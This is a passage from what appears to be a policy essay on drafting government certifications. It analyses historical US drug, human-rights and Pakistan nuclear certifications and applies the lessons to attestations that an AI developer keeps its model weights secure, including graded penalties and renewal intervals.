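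Wording of this kind has remained in use. A Cato Institute commentary that is very critical of the practice reports that in July 2003 the State Department certified Colombia's compliance with human rights conditions for the fifth time in three years. Human Rights Watch reported that Colombian soldiers murdered civilians between 2002 and 2008 and passed them off as combat deaths. Many of those killings came after the 2003 certification, so they are stronger evidence against later ones. The State Department's *Certification Pursuant to Section 7045(a)(3)(B)* (2016) certified that El Salvador was "taking effective steps" to establish an independent body to oversee a regional development plan. The Deputy Secretary of State could truthfully sign that statement before the body existed.

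### "Cooperated fully" against drugs

The American drug certification law, which dates from 1986, had a sharper threshold for which countries it covered than for how they passed. A country counted as a major drug producer if farmers there grew at least 1,000 hectares of coca or opium poppy in a year. Under the U.S. Code's *Annual certification procedures*, the government had to withhold half of the aid planned for each major producer or transit country and vote against development bank loans to it. The president could lift both penalties by certifying one of two things:

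- that during the previous year the country had "cooperated fully with the United States", or had taken adequate steps on its own, to achieve full compliance with the goals of a 1988 United Nations drug convention
- that vital American interests required the aid, in which case he had to describe those interests and weigh them against the harm done by the country's failure to cooperate.

If he certified neither, most remaining aid stopped as well. Congress had 30 days to overturn a certification by joint resolution.

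Chinen shows that "cooperated fully", though it sounds demanding, requires little when read with the rest of the sentence. The convention's goals include crops, money laundering, extradition, chemical ingredients and demand for drugs, and the statute doesn't set how many of them a country must address in a year. It is also unclear whether extraditing one suspect counts as meeting a goal. The country need only cooperate, or take adequate steps, *towards* full compliance. He concludes that an administration could find that even a fairly uncooperative government qualified.

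In February 1997 Mexican authorities arrested General Jesús Gutiérrez Rebollo, the country's top drug enforcement official, on suspicion of taking bribes from traffickers. A few weeks later President Clinton certified that Mexico had cooperated fully. Robert Gelbard, the State Department official in charge of drug policy, argued that the arrest exposed deep corruption but also showed the Mexican president's political courage in confronting it. That reading is reasonable, but if the general had stayed in his post, the administration could presumably have cited the absence of scandal instead. A test that a country passes either way can't distinguish a clean drug agency from a corrupt one.

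Officials also had reasons outside the test. Gelbard insisted that they had decided purely on drug enforcement, but at the same press conference Secretary of State Madeleine Albright spoke about the importance of relations with Mexico. Days later another senior official, Jeffrey Davidow, told a House committee that Mexico shared a 1,900-mile border with the United States and would soon be its second-largest trading partner, and that overturning the certification would probably raise Mexican interest rates. Chinen calls these reasons extra-statutory criteria, and finds that in disputed cases the executive branch almost always argues both that the country met the test and that other considerations favour certifying it anyway.

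Those considerations were legitimate, and Congress had allowed for them. Clinton could have certified Mexico on grounds of vital national interest, which would have meant admitting that it hadn't cooperated fully. Instead he certified that it had, and did so again in 1998, when the head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration testified that he did not believe Mexico had met its drug goals or succeeded in cooperating. That spring Clinton said that automatic sanctions laws put "enormous pressure on whoever is in the executive branch to fudge" the facts.

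Defenders of aid to El Salvador had done something similar. The Heritage Foundation's *Steady Progress in El Salvador* advised people weighing certification to ask only whether Salvadorans would be better off with or without American involvement. That is not one of the four questions Congress wrote into the law, though it may well be the right one for aid policy.

Clinton refused to certify Colombia under the same wording in 1996 and again in 1997, the same year he certified Mexico. The refusal delayed aid and made it harder for Colombia to borrow. In 1998 he let the aid through on grounds of national interest. Rensselaer Lee, an expert who testified to the Senate that year, observed that Mexico had passed every year since 1986 despite complaints about its efforts, while Iran had failed every year despite a vigorous anti-drug programme. By 2001 the test excluded very few countries. Of the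 24 on that year's list, President George W. Bush certified 20 as cooperating, let aid through to two more on grounds of national interest, and refused only Afghanistan and Burma.

In 2002 Congress reversed the test. Under the U.S. Code's *International drug control certification procedures*, the president can avoid the old withholding rule by sending Congress a report each September. In it, the president lists the major drug countries and names any that have "failed demonstrably" over the past 12 months to make substantial efforts to meet their obligations. Those countries lose certain aid unless the president finds that the aid is vital to the national interest.

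Under the old test, a president who was unsure about Mexico had to vouch for it or penalise it. Now he can leave it unnamed, and nobody has to sign anything false. President Trump did not name Mexico in the determination of September 2026. Noroeste's *Trump exige a México perseguir a narcoterroristas y funcionarios corruptos* reports that he credited Mexico with larger drug seizures but also declared that criminal groups dominate large parts of its territory and that corrupt officials have helped the cartels. Those declarations would be hard to reconcile with a signed statement that Mexico had "cooperated fully".

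"Failed demonstrably" is still a judgment, and the last two reports show how much discretion it leaves. In September 2025 Trump applied it to Afghanistan, Bolivia, Burma, Colombia and Venezuela, according to the White House's *President Trump Designates the 2026 "Major's List"* (2025). The Miami Herald's *Trump adds Venezuela to drug-transit list, decertifies Colombia as drug-fighting ally* called this Colombia's first decertification since 1996, but Colombia was also refused certification in 1997. Trump blamed Colombia's political leadership, with which he was in open dispute, and then let the aid continue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Colombia's Antidrug Efforts and the "Failed Demonstrably" Designation*.

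In September 2026 Trump named the same countries except Venezuela. He credited its improvement to the interim president who took over after the United States seized Nicolás Maduro. Colombia had also changed government, but Trump kept it on the list "solely due to" the previous one, according to *US maintains Colombia "failed demonstrably" in fighting drug trafficking* (Alsema, 2026). He said he would consider removing it if the new president made progress.

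The record is mixed on whether the list just tracks which governments Washington likes. Colombia's old government was in office for most of the 12 months under review, so keeping Colombia on the list fits the wording of the law. Bolivia also stayed on, even though Trump praised its new president, because the new government hadn't yet reduced the coca crop. The designation's small effect on aid weakens it more. Mint's *US names India, China, Pakistan among major drug transit, illicit drug-producing countries* reports that aid to Bolivia, Burma and Colombia continues as vital to American interests, so Afghanistan is the only one of the four designated countries without that protection.

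### Narrow, or openly broad

Chinen thinks Congress should require fewer certifications and ask more often for plain reports on how a decision would affect human rights, drugs or weapons proliferation. Where Congress insists on a certification, he advises it to choose one of two extremes.

One option is a very narrow test that turns on precise facts, ideally easy to verify. For drug certifications, Congress could require a set number of seizures or extraditions. A president would be slower to sign if a simple count could embarrass him, and Congress could more easily see if he was wrong. Courts might also be more willing to hear a challenge, although Chinen thinks the rules on who may sue would still block most cases.

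The other is a test so broad that nobody can dispute it, such as "this aid is in the national interest". It still has an advantage, because the president has to admit that the country fails the ordinary standard and that he's helping it anyway. The public then gets an honest account of the trade-off instead of a doubtful claim about human rights.

On this view, the worst wording sounds like a finding of fact but in practice gives officials discretion, as "cooperated fully" and "significant effort" do. The drug law also shows that adding a broad option beside a vague one isn't enough. Clinton could honestly have used the broad option for Mexico, but he avoided it because it would have insulted a neighbour. If Congress wants officials to admit to a trade-off, it has to tighten the vague option until they can't use it to avoid the admission.

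The main objection to narrow tests is that people do only what the tests literally require. Suppose Congress had required Mexico to extradite 20 suspects a year and seize 30 tonnes of cocaine. The government could have met the first requirement by handing over 20 minor dealers. Seizures are an even worse measure, since they tend to rise when traffickers ship more and could fall in a country that had driven the traffickers out. Chinen partly accepts this objection, granting that narrow criteria may be a poor way to address some concerns and could limit what a president can do in an emergency.

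The objection is serious, but it applies less to a developer's own conduct than to a foreign country's drug trade. No list of numbers can show whether Mexico is trying to curb that trade. A developer's access logs, staff permissions and storage locations are much closer to what the reader of its statement wants to know. A drafter can require several of them at once, so that cheating on one doesn't satisfy the rest. Drafters can also revise the list every year or two as they learn how companies get around it.

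A broad statement, such as that a contract serves the national interest, suits government officials better than developers. A president or a Secretary who makes it takes political responsibility for the contract, but readers learn nothing when a developer makes it about its own contract, because every vendor believes it.

### Three drafts of the model-weights statement

The running example is a statement that a developer has kept its model weights secure. "Secure" is a judgment, and the statement doesn't specify how secure, against whom or where. The drafts below cover one calendar year and could go to the Secretary of Commerce or to the developer's own officers for signature.

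A vague version:

> The developer is making significant efforts to keep its model weights secure.

A statement that a developer has made significant efforts to secure its model weights is false only if the developer has almost completely neglected security. It could still be true after a thief had copied every model the company owns, since victims of theft have often made significant efforts. Suppose 99% of developers with secure weights could honestly sign it, and so could 95% of those with insecure weights. A reader who was 80% confident that a developer's weights were secure would be about 81% confident after seeing the signed statement.

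An over-narrow version:

> The developer stored the weights of its main public model in encrypted form on its primary storage system, and every employee with access to that system completed the annual security course.

One unencrypted file on that system, or one employee who skipped the course, would make this statement false, and inspectors could check it in an afternoon. But it would stay true if a contractor copied the weights from a backup, a spy took an unreleased and more capable model, or an intruder read the weights from the servers that answer customers' questions, where the software has to decrypt them to run the model. A developer with very poor security could satisfy it within a week, so it would raise the reader's confidence about as little as the vague version does.

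A checkable version takes more words:

> For every model the developer trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including unreleased and modified versions:
>
> (a) the attached register lists every place that held a complete copy of the weights, including places run by cloud companies and contractors, and everyone who could read the weights;
>
> (b) at least two people on the register approved each new copy before anyone made it, and the log records their names;
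>
> (c) testers chosen by the Department of Commerce spent at least four weeks trying to steal a copy, and the developer closed every successful route within 30 days;
>
> (d) the developer told the department about any sign of unauthorised access within 72 hours of discovering it;
>
> (e) the signer knows of nothing else that would make a reasonable reader doubt that the weights are secure.

Clause (a) is false if a copy is on a server missing from the register or if a former employee's password still works. Clause (b) is false if a copy has only one approval. Clause (c) is false if a route is open on day 31, and clause (d) is false if an internal email discusses a suspected intrusion four days before the report. An inspector or an unhappy employee could find any of these in the developer's records.

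Clause (e) addresses the letter-only objection. Without it, an executive who knew that a senior researcher had been selling secrets could truthfully sign (a) to (d) if the paperwork was in order. But it brings back some judgment, because people can argue about what a reasonable reader would doubt. A signer can also keep (e) true by avoiding questions. It should therefore supplement the factual clauses, not replace them.

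Clauses (a) to (d) cover what the developer and the testers did, which the developer can find out before signing. Some drafters would prefer a shorter text, such as "Nobody has copied the weights without permission." One theft would make that statement false, but the signer can't know whether a theft has happened. Careful people would either refuse to sign or add "to the best of my knowledge", which gives them a reason not to investigate.

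Even in the checkable version, every clause could be true after a foreign intelligence service had stolen the weights, if the testers missed the route it used and nobody noticed the theft. The signature is evidence that the developer met the four requirements in clauses (a) to (d) and that the signer knew of no other serious problem. An official who wants to tell Congress that the weights are "secure" would have to justify that claim separately.

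## Deciding what happens when nobody can sign

Suppose the developer in the model-weights example signs the checkable statement for several years. Then the government's testers find a way to steal the weights, and the developer can't block it within 30 days. Clause (c) is now false, so an honest officer can't sign. What happens next depends on how Congress wrote the rule.

- All of the developer's federal contracts could end at once, or a first missed signature could block only new contracts, with more stopping later.
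- Someone could have the power to waive the consequence, or nobody could.
- Congress or a court might be able to overturn an attestation that the facts don't support, or a refusal that they don't justify.
- Contracts already under way could continue, stop, or end with a refund.

Attesters know the consequences of not signing in advance, so these choices affect how honestly they sign. American policy towards Pakistan illustrates this well, because in little over two decades Congress tried a total cut-off, a partial one and several kinds of waiver on the same country.

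### How Congress wrote the Pressler Amendment

In 1976 Congress passed the Symington Amendment, which barred most aid to countries that traded in uranium enrichment equipment outside international safeguards. Enrichment concentrates the kind of uranium that can fuel a reactor or, at much higher concentrations, a bomb. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 barred aid to countries that exploded a nuclear device. In 1979, Hathaway notes, President Carter found that Pakistan had violated the Symington Amendment by secretly building an enrichment plant, and he cut off its aid.

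The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Pakistan became the main route for American support to the Afghan resistance. In December 1981 Congress let the president exempt Pakistan from the Symington Amendment whenever he found that aid served the national interest. It also approved $3.2 billion of aid over six years. Congress postponed the exemption's expiry date six times, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Assistance to Pakistan* section.

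In March 1984 Senators Alan Cranston and John Glenn persuaded the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to adopt a much stricter condition. Pakistan could receive American military equipment only if the president certified that it did not possess a nuclear explosive device, was not developing one and was not acquiring the means to make one. The next month the committee voted nine to eight to replace this text with one from Larry Pressler and two other Republican senators. The new version dropped "developing" and "acquiring", so its first test covered only possession, and it added a second test, the forecast about the effect of aid. Reagan signed the law on 8 August 1985, and the Pentagon later named it after Pressler.

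American officials already believed that Pakistan was developing a bomb. A 1983 government assessment found "unambiguous evidence" of an active weapons programme, so no president could have truthfully signed the Cranston-Glenn statement. Under the new text, only a finished device would stop the aid. Pressler (1995) acknowledged in a Senate speech, *Pakistan and the F-16's*, that aid could have ended in 1985 without this compromise. A nuclear historian at the University of Lahore, writing in Dawn in 2017, called the law a blessing in disguise for Pakistan. The historian reports that American officials told Pakistan about the law in advance and implied that presidents would sign for as long as the aid package lasted.

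The word "possess" still set some limit. State Department legal advisers, in a report that did not represent the department's official view, thought that a country possessed a device if it had every part, even if it stored the parts in different places. They thought it did not possess one if it lacked an essential part, whether because it couldn't make the part or had decided not to. On this reading, Pakistan could come close to having a bomb and still keep its aid, as long as it did not make one essential part.

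Pressler, in *The Making of Pressler Amendment*, recalls thinking that no president would be able to certify the second test, given Pakistan's past behaviour.

### Five signatures and a smuggling case

Reagan certified Pakistan every year from 1985 to 1988, and Bush did so on 5 October 1989. Bush's one-sentence certification, in his *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (1989), repeats the two statutory tests almost word for word. In letters to Congress, the presidents gave as their reason that American aid was the most effective way to dissuade Pakistan from acquiring a bomb. According to Pressler, they gave the same reason in all five years.

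Senior officials had long known they couldn't rely on Pakistan's word. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* quotes Secretary of State Shultz warning Reagan in 1982 of "overwhelming evidence" that General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler, was breaking his assurances. In 1986 Kenneth Adelman, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote that Zia had "lied to us again" about enriching uranium.

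The hardest year was 1987, when American agents arrested Arshad Pervez in July. Pervez, a Pakistani, had tried to bribe a customs official to let him export a special steel used in enrichment machinery. He was also trying to buy beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons. His arrest made a second law relevant, the Solarz Amendment of 1985, which stopped aid to countries that smuggled American goods for use in a bomb. The law applied only if the president determined that this had happened, and he could waive it for the "common defense and security".

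The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) publishes declassified memoranda written after the arrest. Adelman wanted to stop the aid under the Solarz Amendment and worried that State Department lawyers would "lawyer their way around" it. The State Department warned against a hasty reaction because negotiations with the Soviet Union over Afghanistan were at a critical stage. In August Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Zia that American information indicated enrichment above 90%. Zia had promised Reagan a ceiling of 5%. He laughed off the charge and said the Americans would have to accept his word.

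By November, Shultz was recommending that Reagan certify immediately. Adelman's *Certification on Pakistan* (1987), a memorandum to the president dated 21 November, asked him to wait. Aid deliveries wouldn't restart until December, so Reagan could keep up the pressure for a few more weeks and lose little. The National Security Archive summary does not mention Adelman claiming that Pakistan already had a finished device. The two men seem to have disagreed more about how to use the signature as leverage than about whether the first test was met.

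On 17 December 1987 a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts, and the same day Reagan certified Pakistan. (Pervez later won a new trial and pleaded no contest to one export charge.) Twelve days after the verdict Morton Abramowitz, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote in *Pakistan—Pervez Case and Solarz Amendment* (1987) that the smuggling network could not exist without the Pakistani government's "approval, protection, and funding". On 15 January 1988 Reagan invoked the Solarz Amendment and immediately waived it.

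Within a month, the same president had applied two laws to Pakistan. Under the one that allowed a waiver, he formally confirmed that Pakistan had wanted American materials for making a nuclear device. Under the other, which had no waiver, he certified that aid would significantly reduce the risk of a Pakistani bomb. The waiver let him be candid, but it also meant that Pakistan lost nothing. The comparison is imperfect because a public verdict had made the smuggling hard to deny, and because both statements could have been true, since a country that smuggles steel for a bomb may not have one yet.

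Some officials foresaw the outcome. On 21 December Norman Wulf, Adelman's acting successor, warned Armacost that the United States probably couldn't sustain the relationship after the Afghan war unless Pakistan showed real nuclear restraint now.

### What happened to Richard Barlow

From 1985, Richard Barlow tracked other countries' attempts to smuggle nuclear technology for the CIA and supplied information for the Pakistan certifications. On 22 July 1987 he accompanied General David Einsel, the CIA director's adviser on nuclear proliferation, to a secret briefing for a House subcommittee. Barlow thought several of Einsel's answers about Pakistan were wrong and contradicted him in front of the members.

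Barlow was probably right. Years later he sought compensation, and in *Barlow v. United States* (2002) the hearing officer, Bruggink, noted that the government did not try to defend the accuracy of Einsel's testimony. Bruggink treated that testimony as materially incorrect, though the CIA had later corrected it in writing. Charles Burke, one of Barlow's superiors at the CIA, testified that he believed the error was deliberate. The CIA's own inspector general had concluded in 1991 that there was no basis for accusing the agency of misrepresenting Pakistan's progress to influence the certification.

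In January 1989 Barlow moved to the Defense Department. That July he came to suspect that the CIA had again misled the subcommittee, at a briefing he hadn't attended. On 2 August a defence official, Arthur Hughes, testified in support of selling more F-16 fighters to Pakistan. The testimony prepared for Hughes said that the planes couldn't deliver nuclear weapons without substantial American technical data, and Barlow told his superiors that this was false. According to *What, me worry?*, a commentary from the arms-control think tank BASIC, someone had also rewritten Barlow's analysis to endorse the sale. On 4 August Barlow's supervisor gave him notice of dismissal, and four days later the department suspended his security clearances.

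Investigators have never agreed on whether this was retaliation. Bruggink found that it was not, because the supervisor had wanted Barlow out since April over clashes about his work and manner. He also found that the CIA officers at the July briefing had told the truth, though hesitantly, because not everyone in the room was allowed to hear every secret. The State Department's inspector general, Sherman Funk, wrote that Barlow's "life is now a shambles" because he had voiced unpopular views through official channels, and withdrew his approval from a joint report that cleared the Defense Department. *Inspectors General* (1997), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the joint report's evidence did not fully support its conclusion that there had been no reprisal. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) believes other evidence ultimately corroborated Barlow's allegations about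 Pakistani smuggling and official attempts to conceal it.

Even on Bruggink's account, Congress was poorly placed to judge the certifications. Barlow told his supervisor that he meant to correct the record with two congressional staff members, and the supervisor ordered him not to. Bruggink held that Barlow had no right to discuss the secrets with the staff members even if they had clearances. An attester who badly wants to sign also has little use for analysts who find reasons not to. Burke testified that he and a colleague had tried to move Barlow off Pakistan in 1987 because their office's views on the country had no impact, which made the work a waste of time.

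Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements could isolate an AI developer's security engineers in the same way. A statute could give them a lawful way to report to the Secretary's inspectors and cleared congressional staff, and could protect those who report in good faith even if their suspicions turn out to be wrong. Barlow's claim failed partly because Bruggink thought his suspicions about the 1989 briefing were unreasonable.

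### The refusal of October 1990

Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, but Bush certified Pakistan again that October. A year later he could not certify it, and new aid stopped when the fiscal year began. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Pakistan had been receiving $581 million a year and that the administration had asked for $564 million more.

The Pressler Amendment had no intermediate steps, and no clear rule for deals already in progress. Officials had to settle those one by one.

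- Pakistan had ordered 28 F-16s that the United States now could not deliver. American military credits financed 11 of them, and Pakistan had paid about $650 million of its own money for the other 17. In June 1995 it still had neither the aircraft nor a full refund.
- Millions of dollars of aid that was already in the pipeline continued to flow. Pakistan even used about $150 million more of the American credits to pay for the 11 aircraft after the cut-off.
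- Private American companies went on selling arms to Pakistan. State Department lawyers had concluded that the law restricted sales by the government but not commercial ones. The Los Angeles Times (1992) found that several members of Congress thought these sales might be illegal. Senator Glenn learned of them from a reporter.

Pressler argued that Pakistan knew what the law said and what its own scientists were doing when it bought the planes. That is a fair reply to a complaint about surprise, but Pakistan's money was then stuck for years, which turned a nonproliferation rule into a commercial grievance. In 1995 Pressler himself proposed selling the planes to the Philippines and Taiwan, and he didn't object to using some of the proceeds to compensate Pakistan.

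Bush asked Congress in April 1991 to drop the certification requirement, promising to treat nonproliferation as a priority whether or not the law required it. Congress refused. The Brown Amendment, which passed in 1995 and took effect in early 1996, released most economic aid but kept the ban on military aid.

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. The Glenn Amendment now applied to both countries, and nobody had to certify anything, because a nuclear explosion is hard to deny. Since there were no facts left to shade, the pressure shifted to changing the law. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress soon allowed government financing for wheat sales to Pakistan, which helped American farmers, and Clinton waived most of the sanctions on nonmilitary dealings that December, using a one-year power Congress had granted in October. The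 Congressional Research Service (1999) records that by the end of 1999 Congress had authorised the president to waive the Symington, Glenn and Pressler sanctions on both countries without any time limit.

### Why the signatures stopped

Some accounts credit the law with restraining Pakistan. If it did, the penalty probably did more than the threat, and the restraint ended in 1998. Pakistan stopped producing highly enriched uranium after the cut-off, and Pressler said in 1995 that the sanctions had therefore achieved what $5 billion of aid had not. He also said that Pakistan had made its most important nuclear advances when American aid was at its highest, while presidents were still signing. In the same speech he conceded that Pakistan's decisions not to assemble, deploy or test a weapon had "very little to do" with American aid.

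Others think Congress designed the law to let the aid continue, and the drafting history mostly supports them. The committee removed the words that would have stopped the aid at once, and Pressler writes that the Reagan administration had asked for the law. But many legislators who backed the compromise surely hoped it would also deter Pakistan. The law had no waiver, which a text written purely for show would have included, and in 1990 it did stop the aid.

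A third interpretation is that presidents signed while they needed Pakistan for the war and stopped when they no longer did. The dates fit roughly, and Wulf had predicted it. The 1989 certification doesn't fit well, since Soviet troops had left eight months earlier, although American support for the Afghan resistance continued. The facts about Pakistan had also changed. A British record, *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), describes an American official named Bartholomew telling the Pakistanis that the president couldn't possibly sign while they had nuclear cores, the fissile material at the centre of a bomb. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said on television in 1991 that Pakistan had machined six warheads in July 1990. If the State Department's legal advisers were right about "possess", finished cores could have been the last part Pakistan needed to count as possessing a bomb.

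The evidence against signing grew stronger at about the same time as the reasons for signing grew weaker, so nobody can cleanly separate the two causes using one country. Bush could quite plausibly have refused in 1990 on the evidence alone, and Reagan could plausibly have found a way to sign in 1987 even with the evidence Bush had.

### Harsher consequences and the pressure to sign

In April 1998, a few weeks before the nuclear tests, Clinton complained that automatic sanctions push officials to fudge the facts. He wanted laws that "leave the president some flexibility", according to Deseret News' *Clinton assails automatic sanctions*. Presidents usually want flexibility, so his word alone isn't strong evidence, but Representative James Leach had made a similar point at a 1987 House hearing on the Pervez case. Leach thought the Solarz Amendment put the administration so much on the spot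 that a waiver was "virtually inevitable", and he suggested a partial cut-off instead.

A small calculation shows why they could both be right. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce has to sign each year for a developer with $2 billion of federal contracts. Let L be the harm to the government if it loses all of the developer's work, D the harm from signing a false statement, s the share of the contracts that stops on a refusal, and p the Secretary's estimate of the chance that the statement is false. Signing has an expected cost of p × D and refusing has a cost of s × L. A Secretary who weighs only these costs will sign when

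p < s × (L ÷ D)

Suppose L is 90% of D. Under a total cut-off, s is 1, and the Secretary refuses only if the statement is at least 90% likely to be false. If a refusal stops only a fifth of the contracts, s is 0.2, and the Secretary refuses if the statement is at least 18% likely to be false.

A developer deciding how much to spend on security considers both the size of the penalty and how often it is imposed. Suppose that when a developer's weights are insecure, the Secretary receives patchy evidence, and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%.

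| Share of contracts that stops | Insecure developers that the Secretary refuses | Loss after a refusal | Average loss per insecure developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | $0.4 billion | $328 million |
| 50% | 55% | $1 billion | $550 million |
| 100% | 10% | $2 billion | $200 million |

Halving the penalty nearly triples its average cost to insecure developers, because the Secretary is much more willing to impose it. The result depends on how badly the government needs the developer. If L is 1.2 times D, the Secretary signs under a total cut-off even when certain that the statement is false, but refuses 40% of insecure developers if only half the contracts are at stake. If L is a fifth of D, the Secretary refuses 80% of insecure developers under a total cut-off. Insecure developers then lose $1.6 billion on average, compared with $900 million under a half cut-off.

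Pakistan's case resembles a move from one end of this range to the other. During the war, losing Pakistan would have greatly harmed the American government, and presidents avoided carrying out the threat of a total cut-off. By 1990 L had fallen and p had risen, and Bush refused to certify.

A developer that signs attestations about itself faces the same pressure. In the earlier example, with $2 billion of contracts and a $6 billion penalty, a false signature paid off if the chance of detection was below 25%. If an honest refusal would stop only $400 million of work, with the same penalty, the threshold would fall to 0.4 ÷ 6.4, or about 6%.

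The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a weakness of graded penalties. A rich developer might accept a small loss and leave its security poor. Officials who can choose among several penalties will also tend to choose the mildest. A graded rule therefore needs penalties that get harsher on fixed dates unless the developer fixes the problem.

### Waivers, and work already under way

In the calculation above, a waiver means that refusing to sign leads to the embarrassment of using the waiver instead of the loss of the contracts. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Seeks Flexibility in Imposing Sanctions* reports that Stuart Eizenstat, an under secretary of state, told senators that presidents' power to waive was a defining factor in the effectiveness of sanctions laws on foreign investment in Cuba, Iran and Libya. He contrasted those laws with the automatic sanctions on India and Pakistan.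 He was speaking for the administration that would hold the waiver power.

If waivers are easy to get, benefits can continue despite the conduct the conditions were meant to prevent. The Symington exemption let aid reach Pakistan through the 1980s while the country enriched uranium, and Congress kept renewing the exemption even after 1990, when the Pressler Amendment was blocking the aid anyway. A waiver makes certifications more honest only if officials are willing to use it, and Clinton was unwilling when he certified Mexico's cooperation on drugs.

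Reagan's advisers had also discussed smaller penalties. In December 1987 Wulf proposed withholding particular items, such as radar aircraft, until Pakistan reduced its enrichment. An unidentified reader wrote "NO" beside the proposal. If the law had included such a step, the State Department would have had to argue against applying it, rather than against an optional suggestion.

For the model-weights rule, Congress could write the steps in advance:

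| Time since the missed signature | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Agencies sign no new contracts with the developer, and the Secretary tells Congress which clause failed |
| 60 days | Agencies can't renew or expand existing contracts |
| 180 days | Existing contracts end, except those that an agency head waives one by one, with published reasons, for 90 days at a time |
| At each stage | The developer delivers work that the government has already paid for, or refunds the money |

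The final step is a near-total cut-off, so it brings back some of the pressure to sign. But by then agencies have had six months to find another supplier, so L should be smaller. An agency that can't replace the developer has to say so publicly for each contract, instead of asking the Secretary to sign something false.

The refund rule is there because of the F-16s. A drafter should also say whether "contracts" includes purchases through a reseller or a cloud company, since lawyers will probably use any gap like the one for commercial arms sales. If an agency has built a developer's model into its own systems, stopping the model overnight could harm people who depend on those systems, such as benefit claimants. The statute could allow an existing system to run for a short, fixed period while barring upgrades.

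### Undoing a signature that the facts don't support

Until 1983 many American laws let one or both houses of Congress cancel an executive decision by a simple vote. The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha*. Immigration officials had decided to let Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the country, and the House of Representatives voted to overturn that decision. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president for signature or veto.

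A president who has certified something will normally veto a measure that cancels the certification, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto. Giving Congress longer to respond doesn't change this. In November 1997 the House passed a bill to extend its review of a certification about China's nuclear exports from 30 days to 120, Chinen notes, but opponents of the certification would have needed as many votes on day 120 as on day 30.

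Undoing a refusal is easier if the president wants the benefit back. Congress restored economic aid to Pakistan and later granted the waivers by ordinary majorities, and Clinton signed those laws. Congress needs a supermajority to stop a benefit that the president supports, but only a simple majority to restart one, so the rule favors continuing the benefit.

Courts rarely correct this lean, because they avoid disputes over foreign policy, as the failed lawsuit over El Salvador's certifications showed. The legal scholar Jesse Choper argues that courts should leave disputes between Congress and the president to politics, because each branch has strong incentives to guard its own powers. Other scholars think only judges can break the stalemate. The case of Pakistan is some evidence against Choper's view. Congress had an incentive to guard its powers, but most members also wanted to supply the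 Afghan resistance, and they kept renewing the Symington exemption instead of fighting the certifications.

### When the subject is an American company

The *Chadha* obstacle would fully apply to the Secretary's signature on the model-weights statement. A committee that thought the Secretary had signed without good evidence could hold hearings but couldn't cancel the signature. Congress could attach a ban to a spending bill, which presidents find harder to veto. If the ban named one developer, the company might sue, arguing that the Constitution forbids Congress to punish anyone without a trial. But courts have upheld bans on a named vendor's products when Congress was protecting federal computer systems.

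The courts' reluctance would matter much less here, because a developer that loses its contracts has suffered the kind of concrete harm that lets it sue. A foreign government that loses aid, such as Pakistan's, has no comparable case. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the developer can ask a judge to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. It could also argue that the government owed it notice and a chance to respond. Congress's choice of attester would affect the outcome. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president isn't an agency under this Act, so a refusal by the Secretary would be easier to challenge than one by the president. Judges would still defer to the government on national security, especially where it relied on secret evidence.

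The right to sue would protect a developer from a Secretary who refuses to sign out of spite or to gain leverage in another dispute. But almost nobody could sue over a signature the Secretary should have withheld. Taxpayers and worried members of Congress usually can't show a personal injury, though a rival bidder that lost a contract to the developer perhaps could. A Secretary can therefore expect a lawsuit for wrongly refusing but at most a bad congressional hearing for wrongly signing, which is another disadvantage of refusing to include in the calculation above.

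Congress could reduce the imbalance by requiring the same clause-by-clause written findings for a signature as for a refusal, and by sending both to an inspector general. Checkable wording would also help, because a Secretary defending a refusal in court would much rather show that testers could still reach the weights on day 31 than argue about whether the developer's efforts were "significant".

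## Setting how often the statement must be renewed

If the developer truthfully signs the checkable version of the model-weights statement in January, and a contractor copies the weights to a server that isn't on the register in March, agencies would go on relying on the January signature until the next one was due. The interval between signatures limits how out of date a statement can get. Renewal also requires somebody to decide, on a date everyone knows in advance, whether the benefit continues. A drafter who thinks only about keeping the statement up to date will tend to choose too short an interval.

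### How fast a signature goes stale

The simplest model assumes that a condition fails at a constant rate r and stays broken until the next renewal. Divide the time since signing, t, into n short slices. The chance of a failure in any one slice is about rt ÷ n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rt ÷ n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

P(still true after time t) = e^(−rt)

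If the condition stops holding at a constant rate r of 0.3 a year, it lasts a little over three years on average. A statement that was true at signing has a 93% chance of still being true after three months and a 74% chance after twelve. For someone who relies on it on a random day within an interval of length T, the average chance that it is still true is (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ rT, which is higher than the chance on the last day.

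| Interval | Still true on the last day | Still true on a random day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 74% | 86% |
| 6 months, as the FRONTIER Act would require of private verifiers | 86% | 93% |
| 3 months | 93% | 96% |
| 1 month | 98% | 99% |

A statement may be false when it is signed, or it may become false before the next renewal. In the earlier Bayes example, the chance that the weights were secure was 85% after a signature, or 97.5% if an outsider checked the statement. By the last day of a one-year interval, those figures fall to 63% and 72%. With three-month intervals, they fall only to 79% and 90%.

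In this example, quarterly renewal helps more than adding the check, but the gain is probably smaller than calculated. The formula is only right if somebody takes a fresh look each time. A developer that missed the contractor's copy in March may well miss it again in June and sign in good faith.

### Iran, 2015 to 2018

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. A few weeks before they finished negotiating, Congress had passed a law to keep a say in the outcome, U.S. Congress' *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (2015). At least every 90 days, the president had to determine whether he could certify that:

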